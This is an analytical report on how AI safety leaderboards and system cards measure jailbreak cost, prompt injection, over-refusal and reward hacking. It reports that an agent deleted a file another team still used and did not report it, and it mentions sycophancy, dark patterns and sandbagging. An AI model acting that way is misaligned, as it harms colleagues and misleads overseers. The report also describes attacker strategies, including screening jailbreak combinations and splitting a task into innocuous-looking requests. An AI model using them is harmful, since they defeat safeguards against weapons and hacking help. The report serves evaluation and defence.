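A real attacker may need only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. An appendix to *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore estimates the cost for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time. This attacker first tests each combination on eight requests and drops it unless at least four succeed. Any that survive face further requests, up to a total of 103. That is enough to have an 80% chance of accepting a jailbreak that works 85% of the time, and only a 5% chance of accepting one that works 75% of the time. The expected cost is

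c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × r,

where c is the price of one request, s is the share of combinations that pass the first screen, N is the number of combinations in the pool, W is the number expected to pass both tests, and r is a correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose each request costs 2 cents, one combination in ten passes the screen, and one in 50 passes both tests. The attacker sends an average of 17.5 requests per combination (8 + 0.1 × 95), which costs 35 cents. Finding a jailbreak takes 50 combinations on average, so the expected cost is $17.50 before any correction for duplicates. An attacker who skipped the screen and sent all 103 requests for every combination would spend $103 on average.

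The correction r increases the cost when the successful combinations resemble each other. FAR.AI reasons that ten variations on one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas do. Including this correction in a price is debatable, because someone who draws combinations at random from a fixed pool will find the first success just as quickly whether or not the other successes resemble it. The similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all ten variations with one fix.

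The screen makes a large difference to the estimates:

| Model and attacker | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with screen | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, without screen | $719 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without screen | $3,300 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |

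A universal jailbreak for hacking with Grok costs $24, $206 or $954, depending on the method. FAR.AI also varied the other assumptions, and the order of the models never changed. The figures are useful for ranking models, but FAR.AI warns against reading them as market prices. They include only the fees for using the model and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They also leave out the risk of getting caught or losing the account.

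### Why "none found" gives only a bound

When a search finds nothing, dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks gives no answer, because the number is zero. Statisticians can still say how common jailbreaks might be. By the formula for repeated attempts, n random combinations all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is now the share of combinations that work. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

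(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. With 1,000 failures, the upper limit is 3/1,000, or one combination in 333. In a pool of 100 million combinations, that would allow for about 300,000 working jailbreaks. The rule requires random draws, so it doesn't strictly apply to the 500 combinations the expert chose.

When random search found nothing for a model in a given domain, FAR.AI applies the same rule by setting W to about 3 in its cost formula, as if three combinations had worked. This gives the $14,200 bound it reports in every such case.

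The bound is $14,200 both with and without the screen, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. If nearly every combination fails the screen, the attacker sends eight requests for each one instead of 103, and the bound should fall to about $1,100. FAR.AI's actual spending on Gemini, $5 per combination, suggests a similar total of about $1,700 for 333 combinations, though prices differ between models. So $14,200 appears to be the bound for an attacker who tests every combination in full.

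If so, the hundredfold gap in the launch statement comes from comparing two different kinds of attacker. Without the screen on either side, a universal jailbreak costs $719 to $954 on Grok (outside biology) and at least $14,200 on Claude Fable 5, or 15 to 20 times as much. The real gap could be far larger, because nobody knows whether any of these combinations would break Claude.

The bound also applies to the average cost, so some lucky attackers will spend less. If one combination in 333 worked, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding a working one in the first 100 tries.

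### Attacks that adapt to the target

The most important omission is attacks that adapt to the target's replies. FAR.AI left these out because it could not afford a separate search for each of the many combinations and requests. It acknowledges that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop improving. The omission therefore matters most for the two models with the best results. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

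Other testers have found universal jailbreaks for models on which FAR.AI found none. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in its test. FAR.AI later tried its 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. The two results are compatible, since OpenAI updated its safeguards between the tests and the institute's experts were free to adapt their attacks. Penligent, a security company, reports that the institute also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours, and that OpenAI fixed the specific attacks.

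*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It also says that an alleged jailbreak, limited to hacking, led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. The article appeared less than a week after the leaderboard. A buyer who took "none found" to mean "none exists" would have been misled, though FAR.AI never made that claim.

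An attacker with more money could also search much harder. OpenAI says its automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used over 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by a specialised AI chip). A government could run a search of that size, which would be beyond most criminals.

The cost also doesn't show how much a jailbreak helps the attacker, because FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant but not that they were correct. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. An expensive jailbreak that produces working instructions would then be graded as more serious than a cheap one that produces confident but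 wrong answers.

### Effort in expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to break a model's safeguards. In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares two models released six months apart. His team took about 10 minutes to break the older one and more than seven hours to break the newer one. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute puts the difference at fortyfold and reports finding vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

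The time needed to break a model's safeguards varies as much within a model as between models. For one model, Davies reports about five hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different developers took between 30 minutes and five hours. More capable models were only slightly harder to break, and capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes most of the improvement to developers' investment in specific defences, such as separate filters.

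Counting expert hours includes the adaptation that FAR.AI leaves out, and can make a strong model look much cheaper to break. At $200 an hour, the six expert hours for GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's bound. But few people have the skill and experience of the institute's team, which has worked on jailbreaks with most of the leading developers.

Davies calls the measure "pretty rough", and it does have weaknesses. Another team might take twice as long, and the same team gets faster as it builds better tools. The team also used a public attack it already knew to break the older model in 10 minutes, while the seven hours may include time spent discovering an attack. Smartcard evaluators give separate scores for finding an attack and for carrying it out.

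Automated attacks make hours of human red teaming harder to interpret. UK AISI reports that a fully automated attack defeated a defence against which human red teamers had achieved only one complete success in more than 3,700 hours.

### Effort in computation

Researchers can also measure how much computation an attack uses. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of a *work factor* from computer security, where it means the computational effort needed to break a system. They do so because a success rate after ten attempts does not distinguish a model that complies at once from one that refuses nine times and then complies.

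The researchers count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A model with N parameters needs about 2 × N × L operations to process L tokens (words or parts of words), so a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 3.5 trillion operations to write 250 tokens. After each step of an attack, they plot the share of harmful requests that have succeeded so far against the average number of operations used. They use this *risk-compute curve* to find the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate.

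The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models. One attack uses ready-made templates, and the other uses the model's gradients to search for effective text. Computation is in trillions of operations.

| Parameters | Templates: computation to reach 50% | Templates: success after ten steps | Gradients: computation to reach 50% | Gradients: success after ten steps |
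|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 98% | 173.7 | 81% |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 94% | 399.7 | 73% |

The gradient attack takes 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, while the template attack takes only 2.8 times as much, so an attacker would use the templates. Much of the twentyfold increase comes from the size of the model rather than its resistance, because a model with 14 times as many parameters needs about 14 times as many operations for each step.

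The curves are most useful when they cross. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training. When another model repeatedly rewrote the prompts, the original resisted better at low budgets and the safety-trained version resisted better at higher ones, so a test at a single budget could have ranked either model first. Against the gradient attack, the safety-trained version was weaker at every budget. The computation needed to break it with templates also varied about fivefold between types of harm.

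The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and none of the attacks adapted to a specific defence. Counting operations also suits open-weight models better than commercial ones. Developers usually keep the size of commercial models secret, so the cost in dollars is a more practical measure of attacks on them.

### A floor, and the weakest model

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which covers the same kinds of jailbreak as the leaderboard. To meet it, a model needs reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found jailbreak of these kinds reliably gets the model to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. The standard covers only fixed attacks, and FAR.AI plans to raise it as attacks and defences improve.

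FAR.AI describes the standard as a floor. A model that fails it is clearly behind, since other developers already use, and have publicly described, defences that would have stopped the attacks. These include input and output filters and monitoring of the model's reasoning, layered so that one defence can catch what another misses. A model that passes may still fail against an attack outside the test. The standard is therefore a sensible minimum for governments buying AI systems, which is one of the uses FAR.AI suggests, and they could also require a minimum cost to jailbreak. But meeting these requirements would not justify calling a system secure.

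FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that everyone's safety depends heavily on the weakest models, because an attacker who fails against one can try another. If several models can give the same help, the attacker's cost is the lowest of their individual costs, which among the four on the leaderboard is Grok's $58. Making Claude ten times harder to break would not change that minimum, but raising Grok's cost to $1,000 would increase it to Gemini's $278.

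This is a strong argument for a minimum standard across all models, but stronger safeguards still matter. Models differ in ability, and the most capable one may give help that an attacker cannot get elsewhere. A bank choosing an assistant also cares about the safeguards on the model it will use, whatever criminals can do with others. Each model therefore needs its own rating, even if a regulator worries mainly about the weakest safeguards.

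The lowest cost of breaking a model's safeguards is probably below $58, because the leaderboard covers only four commercial models. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain tested. A public jailbreak for the previous version worked on it unchanged. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of this model to draft hazardous requests for the leaderboard. Attackers can also remove the safeguards from any open-weight model by altering the model itself, which no filter on a company's servers can prevent.

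A separate index from the security vendor F5 (2026) partly supports the July ranking. In August, it placed Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. But the order can change quickly. In a later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, the newer Grok 4.7 High is third with a score of 93.31, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 Max Effort at 92.30. F5 uses different attacks and does not estimate costs, so its scores can't be used to update FAR.AI's dollar figures. They suggest, however, that buyers should not assume the $58 figure for Grok 4.5 applies to its successors.

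## Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan: one combined score or several

On 1 December 2026, two companies launched public safety ratings. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, combined five evaluations into a single Safety Index. Gray Swan, an AI security company, gave each hazard a separate figure in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. A buyer can use the Index to rank the whole market in a few seconds. The tracker takes longer to read because it has 17 benchmarks, and a model near the top of one may rank much lower on another.

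### Five evaluations in one score

The Safety Index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. They include hacking attacks, self-harm, child abuse, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis left out subjects where the right answer depends on judgement, such as bias and manipulation, and plans to add more of them later.

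Four of the five evaluations are Artificial Analysis's own versions of public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. In the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, testers use common adversarial techniques to see whether a model still refuses. Ordinary use and adversarial pressure therefore both count towards the score, but readers can't tell from the score alone how a model did in each. MLCommons' Resilience Gap, by contrast, is the difference between a model's results in the two conditions.

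For each type of harm, the testers send both harmful and harmless requests. For example, someone might ask which cleaning products they should never mix because they want to avoid making toxic gas. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* has a set of sensitive but benign prompts that a model should answer and a set of toxic prompts that it should refuse. The lab's version detects refusals by searching for stock phrases. This takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it could mistake a reply that opens with an apology and then helps for a refusal.

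Artificial Analysis combines two rates into its score. Let R be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and C the share of harmless requests that it answers. The Index is a mean of the two that gives more weight to refusals. In its simplest form, such a mean is

score = w · R + (1 − w) · C,

where w is the weight on refusals and is greater than one half.

The company includes C mainly because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. It gives R more weight because the harms are serious. It also wants to help users and decision-makers choose a model, and a purchasing officer choosing among 56 models does need a way to shorten the list. These are good reasons to measure both rates. But the first is a weak reason to merge them, because a reader who saw 100% for refusals beside 0% for answering harmless requests would not mistake that model for a good one.

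### How two different models can tie

In an invented example, the weight on refusals is two-thirds, and one harmful request in five comes with an adversarial technique.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests refused | 96% | 95% |
| Adversarial harmful requests refused | 91% | 45% |
| All harmful requests refused (R) | 95% | 85% |
| Harmless requests answered (C) | 70% | 90% |
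| **Combined score** | **86.7** | **86.7** |

More than half of the attacks succeed against Model F, compared with fewer than one in ten against Model E. But Model E also refuses three in ten harmless questions. A pharmacy chain choosing a reference tool for its staff would probably prefer F, because pharmacists ask about dangerous substances all day and have little reason to attack the tool. A company running a chatbot for anonymous members of the public should be much more worried that F resists only 45% of attacks.

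The scores tie partly because the averaging happens twice. Model F's refusal rate under attack is 46 points lower than E's, but attacks make up only a fifth of the harmful requests, so this lowers R by about nine points. R counts for two-thirds of the final score, so the loss there is about six points. F makes up for that, and for a slightly lower refusal rate on plain requests, by answering more harmless questions.

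The tie also depends on the weight. F would win by 87.5 to 82.5 with equal weights, while E would win by 90 to 86 with a weight of 80% on refusals. No experiment can determine the right weight, because the choice depends on how many unanswered harmless questions someone would accept to prevent one harmful answer. The pharmacy and the public chatbot have good reasons to choose different weights.

Even the type of mean matters. Under the simple formula with a two-thirds weight, a model that refuses everything still scores 66.7, ahead of one that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 75% of harmless ones. A weighted harmonic mean,

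1 / (w/R + (1 − w)/C),

gives the model that refuses everything a score of zero, because this kind of mean falls sharply when either rate is very low. It would also break the tie, with 86.6 for Model F and 84.9 for Model E.

### Open-weight models without their filters

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, but it runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, the separate filters that check inputs and outputs. It says the evaluation simulates what a motivated person could do with each model. Such a person can download an open-weight model and run it without a filter, but cannot switch off a filter on OpenAI's servers.

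This threat model is sensible for the general public, but it is quite generous to open-weight models because it leaves out attackers who retrain the model to remove its refusals.

The comparison can mislead a buyer, however. If a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own computers and patients can reach it only through a good filter, the hospital's system may be considerably safer than the score suggests. It might also refuse harmless questions more often. The Index rates only the model, so the hospital would have to test the whole system to find out.

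Artificial Analysis publishes a separate ranking for open-weight models, which avoids some of this difficulty. Comparing models within that ranking is fairer than comparing an unfiltered model with a commercial service that has several layers of defence.

### A figure for each hazard

Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks, keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, and publishes a report on each model. These are three of the newest:

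| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns measure resistance to adversarial pressure. Testers use jailbreaks, some in a single message and some spread over a conversation, to try to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Each figure is the chance that one attempt succeeds.

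*Reward hacking* is when an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the test of success without doing the job properly. It can happen without an attacker. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several software teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The reward hacking figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

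Astra beats Neon on all three measures, so any weighted average would also put Astra first. But the size of its lead varies. Neon's rate is about twice Astra's for biological misuse, four times for chemical misuse and ten times for reward hacking. A buyer who wants an agent to tidy up shared files would learn much more from the reward hacking rates than from an average.

Other models rank differently from one hazard to the next. According to a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), two Gemini 4 models resisted prompt injection best, with Anthropic's Claude models close behind. On reward hacking, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, and Faisal gives a range of 8.0% to 19.5% for the Gemini 4 family. A company whose agent reads email from strangers might therefore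 choose a different model than a company whose agent works only on internal files.

The tracker also includes less dramatic failures in ordinary use. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% for dark patterns (manipulative ways of steering users). Neither involves a forbidden request, so a count of refusals would miss both.

Small differences in the reward-hacking column may not be meaningful. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal reports a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches Sol's 1.1% at the low end and Neon's 8.0% at the high end. A margin of that size could not explain the difference between Astra's 0.8% and the 62.8% of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst model on the list.

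Gray Swan has commercial interests in this market. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as a security company, and Faisal says it sells private evaluations to AI developers. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It is developing 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last for prompt injection, so the partnership evidently did not secure a favorable result there. Nvidia also helped develop the list of risks that Artificial Analysis published with its Index, and Gray Swan supported that work. These ties are a reason not to treat the two ratings as wholly independent of the industry or of each other.

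### What counts as an attempt

A 1.4% chance per attempt is hard to interpret without knowing what an attempt is and who makes it. Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests with cash prizes. Kahn reports a $300,000 prize fund for the version it relaunched in October 2026. In the contest of 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages, and 157,308 of these broke a model's safeguards. The success rate per attempt was 2.8% overall and ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

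Here, each message counts as one attempt. If a contestant spends nine messages setting up a story and succeeds with the tenth, the success rate is 10%, even though the conversation as a whole succeeded.

The average also combines contestants with very different results. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 ever broke a model, and they averaged 133 successes each. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 messages would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Many of the unsuccessful contestants may have sent only a few messages and given up. Even so, the contest rate describes neither the typical beginner nor the skilled minority, who matter most if the threat model includes an expert.

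For prompt injection, the tracker also reports the chance of at least one success within several different attacks. InternetUA gives these figures for 15 attacks:

| Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attacks |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |

Such a number is easy to misread. Faisal writes that attacks on Nemotron succeeded in 94.3% of 15 attempts, which would mean that about 14 of the 15 worked. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 17% each would be enough to give a 94.3% chance of at least one success in 15 tries. Nemotron's result is poor on either reading, but the difference would matter to a company that expects one or two attacks a year.

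A reader might also convert in the other direction, from Astra's 1.4% for chemical misuse to a rate for someone who tries 15 times. The formula for repeated attempts gives 19%, but if the successes all come from a few requests that work every time, the figure stays at 1.4%. The single-attempt rate cannot show where in that range the model falls.

### Five tries at the same request

Arena, a company that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, has measured what happens when someone tries again. It is separate from Gray Swan's contests of the same name. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), describes the safety ranking for agents that Arena released on 3 December 2026. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering hacking, fraud and invasions of privacy. It had 15 open-weight models attempt each request five times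 in a sandbox, a sealed environment without internet access or real accounts. Other models judged whether each had helped.

The requests came from real users, and nobody pressed the agents with follow-up messages, so the single-run results are closer to ordinary use than to adversarial pressure. A person who repeats a refused request hoping for a different answer applies some pressure, but needs no skill to do it.

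| | Runs in which the agent complied | Requests that worked at least once in five runs | Prediction if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | About 15% | 28.8% | 56% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 44.2% | 68.3% | 95% |

The average compliance rate nearly doubled over five tries, but the formula predicts that it would nearly quadruple. Part of the discrepancy in the first row comes from applying the formula to an average of very different models. Inkling 2 Small, for example, complied in only 3.6% of runs, so five tries could not raise its rate by much. Averaging across models can't explain the discrepancy in the second row, which covers only MiniMax M3.1 Flash. That model must have complied much more often with some requests than with others.

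The type of crime explains little of this. Agents complied with 18.9% of fraud requests and 11.6% of hacking requests. If every request of the same type had the same chance of success, at least one of five tries would succeed for about 65% of the fraud requests and 46% of the hacking requests. The large differences must be between individual requests of the same type.

A simple model reproduces the average almost exactly. Suppose an agent never complies with 70% of requests and complies half the time with the other 30%. A single try then works for 15% of requests. After five tries, each request in the 30% group has a 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%, chance of having worked at least once, so the overall rate is 29%, and further tries would add almost nothing.

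But other explanations fit just as well. The chance of success might instead vary smoothly across requests, from almost never to almost always. Statisticians often describe such a spread with a *beta distribution*, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. A beta distribution with parameters 0.13 and 0.72 also gives a success rate of about 15% for one try and 29% for five. The two explanations give very different success rates if the attacker keeps trying.

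| Assumption | 1 try | 5 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 15% chance | 15% | 56% | Almost 100% |
| 30% of requests have a 50% chance, the rest none | 15% | 29% | 30% |
| Chances follow a beta distribution | 15% | 29% | 52% |

Arena's results for one try and for five don't show whether 100 tries would succeed for 30% of requests or 52%. If an attacker could realistically make 100 tries, testers have to make 100 as well. Some developers publish their own multi-attempt results, and a rating should state the number of attempts beside each of these figures.

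Because the risk is concentrated in a small group of requests, developers may be able to fix it more easily than a weakness spread evenly across all of them. But the concentration also helps attackers with flexible goals. A fraudster who doesn't mind which scam he runs can drop the requests that fail and use the ones that work, so an average over all 735 requests greatly understates the risk he poses.

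Arena's runs repeated the same request unchanged, so the 28.8% figure is better evidence about impatient users than about skilled attackers, who reword a request after each refusal.

Arena also found that refusals are harder to count for agents than for chatbots. Agents complied in 26.9% of runs when their first move was to use a tool, but in only 2.1% when they began with a written reply. In 29.5% of cases, according to 凤凰网科技, the agent took an action before refusing. A test that searched the final message for an apology would count these cases as refusals, even if the agent had already sent a fraudulent email.

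Arena calls the ranking a preview. It has not yet tested closed commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, though it plans to. The results therefore show that extrapolation can fail badly, but they cannot be used to correct Astra's 1.4%.

### How many dimensions do safety scores have?

One number would be enough if models that did well on one safety test always did well on the others. Researchers can check this statistically, and their results depend on which tests they include.

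Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Safetywashing* because they worried that developers could present a more capable model as a safer one. They first collected 26 chat models' scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They put the tests on a common scale and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most (the first principal component). This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, so general ability was fairly close to a single quantity.

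They then ranked the models by this ability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the ability ranking. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which grades how well a model's answers match human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, the voting site that grew into Arena. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams.

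In 2024, researchers commonly used both benchmarks to measure alignment, or how well a model does what people want. A combined safety score that included them would have risen as models became more capable, whether or not anyone had worked on safety. The models in the study are long out of date, and tests of human preference are quite different from tests of refusal, so its results are weak evidence about the Safety Index. Artificial Analysis plots its Index against a measure of intelligence, which lets readers check for the same problem. Davies's comparison of recent models suggests that resistance to attack depends much less on capability.

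A larger study from the UK AI Security Institute asked how the safety benchmarks relate to each other. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to work out how much each question reveals about a student. In a common version, the chance that a model gives the safe answer to a question is

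P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's level on some trait, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

If a = 2, a model with θ = 1 answers a question of difficulty 0 safely 88% of the time and a model with θ = −1 does so 12% of the time, so the question separates them well. If a = 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, and testers would need a great many such questions to tell the models apart.

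Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors, rather than one trait, explained most of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A single θ would not distinguish a strict but untruthful model from a truthful but lax one. This is good evidence against relying on one number for safety as a whole.

The study is much weaker evidence for separating ordinary use from adversarial pressure, since resistance to attack is not one of its three factors. A statistical analysis can find only differences that show up in the test results, so if few of the benchmarks used strong attacks, two models could look identical in this study and still differ under attack as much as Models E and F do. Direct comparisons such as FAR.AI's are stronger evidence for a separate attack score. In that comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro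 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on plain requests, but jailbreaks worked only on Gemini.

The first factor is also a problem for the Safety Index. If a strict model refuses more requests of every kind, its refusal rate rises and its compliance rate falls. These changes partly cancel in a weighted mean, so a strict model can score the same as a lenient one, as roughly happened with Models E and F.

Cost is a common objection to reporting several scores, but a method from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues weakens it considerably. For several benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to estimate a model's full score if testers chose each question based on the model's earlier answers. This cut the cost of evaluation by 97% to 99%. Testers could also use the method to detect some simple cases of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, and to tell when a company had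 replaced the model behind its service. But ten questions would not be enough to find a rare jailbreak, so the savings apply mainly to the ordinary-use half of a rating.

Publishers can still offer a combined score for people who want a quick ranking, as long as they print its components beside it, because readers can't work out the components from a score of 86.7 alone. With those figures, the pharmacy could weight refusals and harmless answers equally and choose Model F, while the operator of the public chatbot could look only at the 91% and 45% for adversarial requests and choose Model E.

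## Developers' system cards: results for harmless, harmful and hostile input

A *system card* is a report that a developer publishes with a new model on how it tested the model and what it found. Developers usually report their safety results separately rather than as one score. Anthropic, for example, gives separate figures for harmless requests, plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection. But it ran some of these tests with the model's safeguards on and others with them off, so the figures don't all apply to the same system.

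### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has strict filters for biology and hacking, while Mythos has looser filters and is only for vetted users. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors, which have the same arrangement. Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows that the new card divides its results in much the same way, with separate sections for harmful requests and prompt injection. The figures below are from the September card, so they are one version old.

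OpenAI's figures are for GPT-6 Astra, also from September and since followed by GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model and input | Result | Attempts | Does the attacker adapt? | Safeguards | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, harmless requests | 0% refused (0.34% on claude.ai) | One message | No attacker | Filters off | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1, plainly harmful requests | 94.67% handled safely (99.53% on claude.ai) | One message | No attacker | Filters off | Anthropic |
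| Fable 5.1, hacking jailbreaks | No universal jailbreak found | Over 6,500 requests | Yes | Filters on | Trajectory Labs |
| Fable 5.1, prompt injection, known attacks | 0.1% succeed at first try, 1.0% within 15 | 1 to 15 | No | Filters on, injection probes off | Gray Swan |
| Fable 5.1, prompt injection, coding | 9.26% of attempts succeed (2.05% with probes) | 200 per scenario | Trained on the same scenarios, against older models | Tested with and without probes | Gray Swan |
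| GPT-6 Astra, hacking jailbreaks | 91.5% refused | Not given with the figure | Not given with the figure | Not given with the figure | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, harmless and harmful requests | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both | Not given with the claim | Some prompts from human attackers | Not given with the claim | OpenAI |

In its safety overview, OpenAI claims a "Pareto improvement" for the last row, meaning Astra improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. The prompts came partly from real use and partly from red-teamers, so the claim combines ordinary use with adversarial pressure.

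Outside groups have also tested Google's Gemini 4. PromptArmor, a security company, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one to get any attack through on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's tracker also records successful prompt injections on that model, which contradicts PromptArmor's claim unless the claim was made before the tracker appeared.

### The harmless requests had no filter to pass

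Anthropic measured its 0% over-refusal rate without the filters that Fable 5.1's users encounter. It says it chose a wide safety margin for hacking and that the filters will still block some harmless requests, though fewer than on Fable 5. When a filter triggers, most of Anthropic's products pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points to a footnote in which Anthropic reports that the hacking safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to hacking.

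A model without filters achieved the perfect score on harmless requests, but the strong result against jailbreaks came from a model with filters, so no customer gets both. A fair two-part rating would have to test the harmless requests with the same filters that the attackers faced.

The results also depend on how customers reach the model. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without standing instructions on the API, the interface that software companies connect to. On claude.ai, its own chat site, Anthropic adds a set of them. The model handled 5.33% of harmful requests badly on the API and 0.47% on claude.ai, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from zero on the API to 0.34% on claude.ai. The improvement easily justifies the extra refusals, but companies that build on the API have to write such instructions themselves. The 5.33% probably overstates the danger because Anthropic grades strictly.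 Many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included some practical detail about doing it more safely.

On the API, Fable 5.1 handled 99.30% of single messages about suicide and self-harm safely, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations on the subject (±14 percentage points). On claude.ai, it did so in 94% of conversations. Anthropic marks conversations differently from single messages, so the two kinds of rate are not on the same scale, but the 60% is far more relevant to a buyer who wants a chatbot for teenagers.

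Another Claude model plays the user in these conversations, following a character and tactics that Anthropic's experts have written. Some characters are ordinary users, such as a person in distress. Others apply adversarial pressure, such as a propagandist who gradually reveals his purpose. Anthropic reports each subject separately, so a reader can sort the subjects into ordinary use and adversarial pressure by hand. An average over all the conversations would mix the two conditions again.

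### Who decides what counts as a jailbreak

Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. The testers found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic then read the transcripts. In one, the model had only found and repaired a flaw, which the rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of these sessions ended in a working attack, after a weaker model supplied the parts that Fable 5.1 had not.

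Anthropic maintains that Fable 5.1 gave only help that its policy permits, and that weaker models could probably have done the same work without it. The second claim is a prediction that testers could check by giving a weaker model the whole job. Until someone does, the number of breaks is either zero or four, depending on whether the rating counts an attack that someone assembles from permitted pieces. A developer that grades its own contractor's findings has an obvious interest in reporting zero, though Anthropic deserves credit for describing the sessions in enough detail for readers to disagree with its conclusion.

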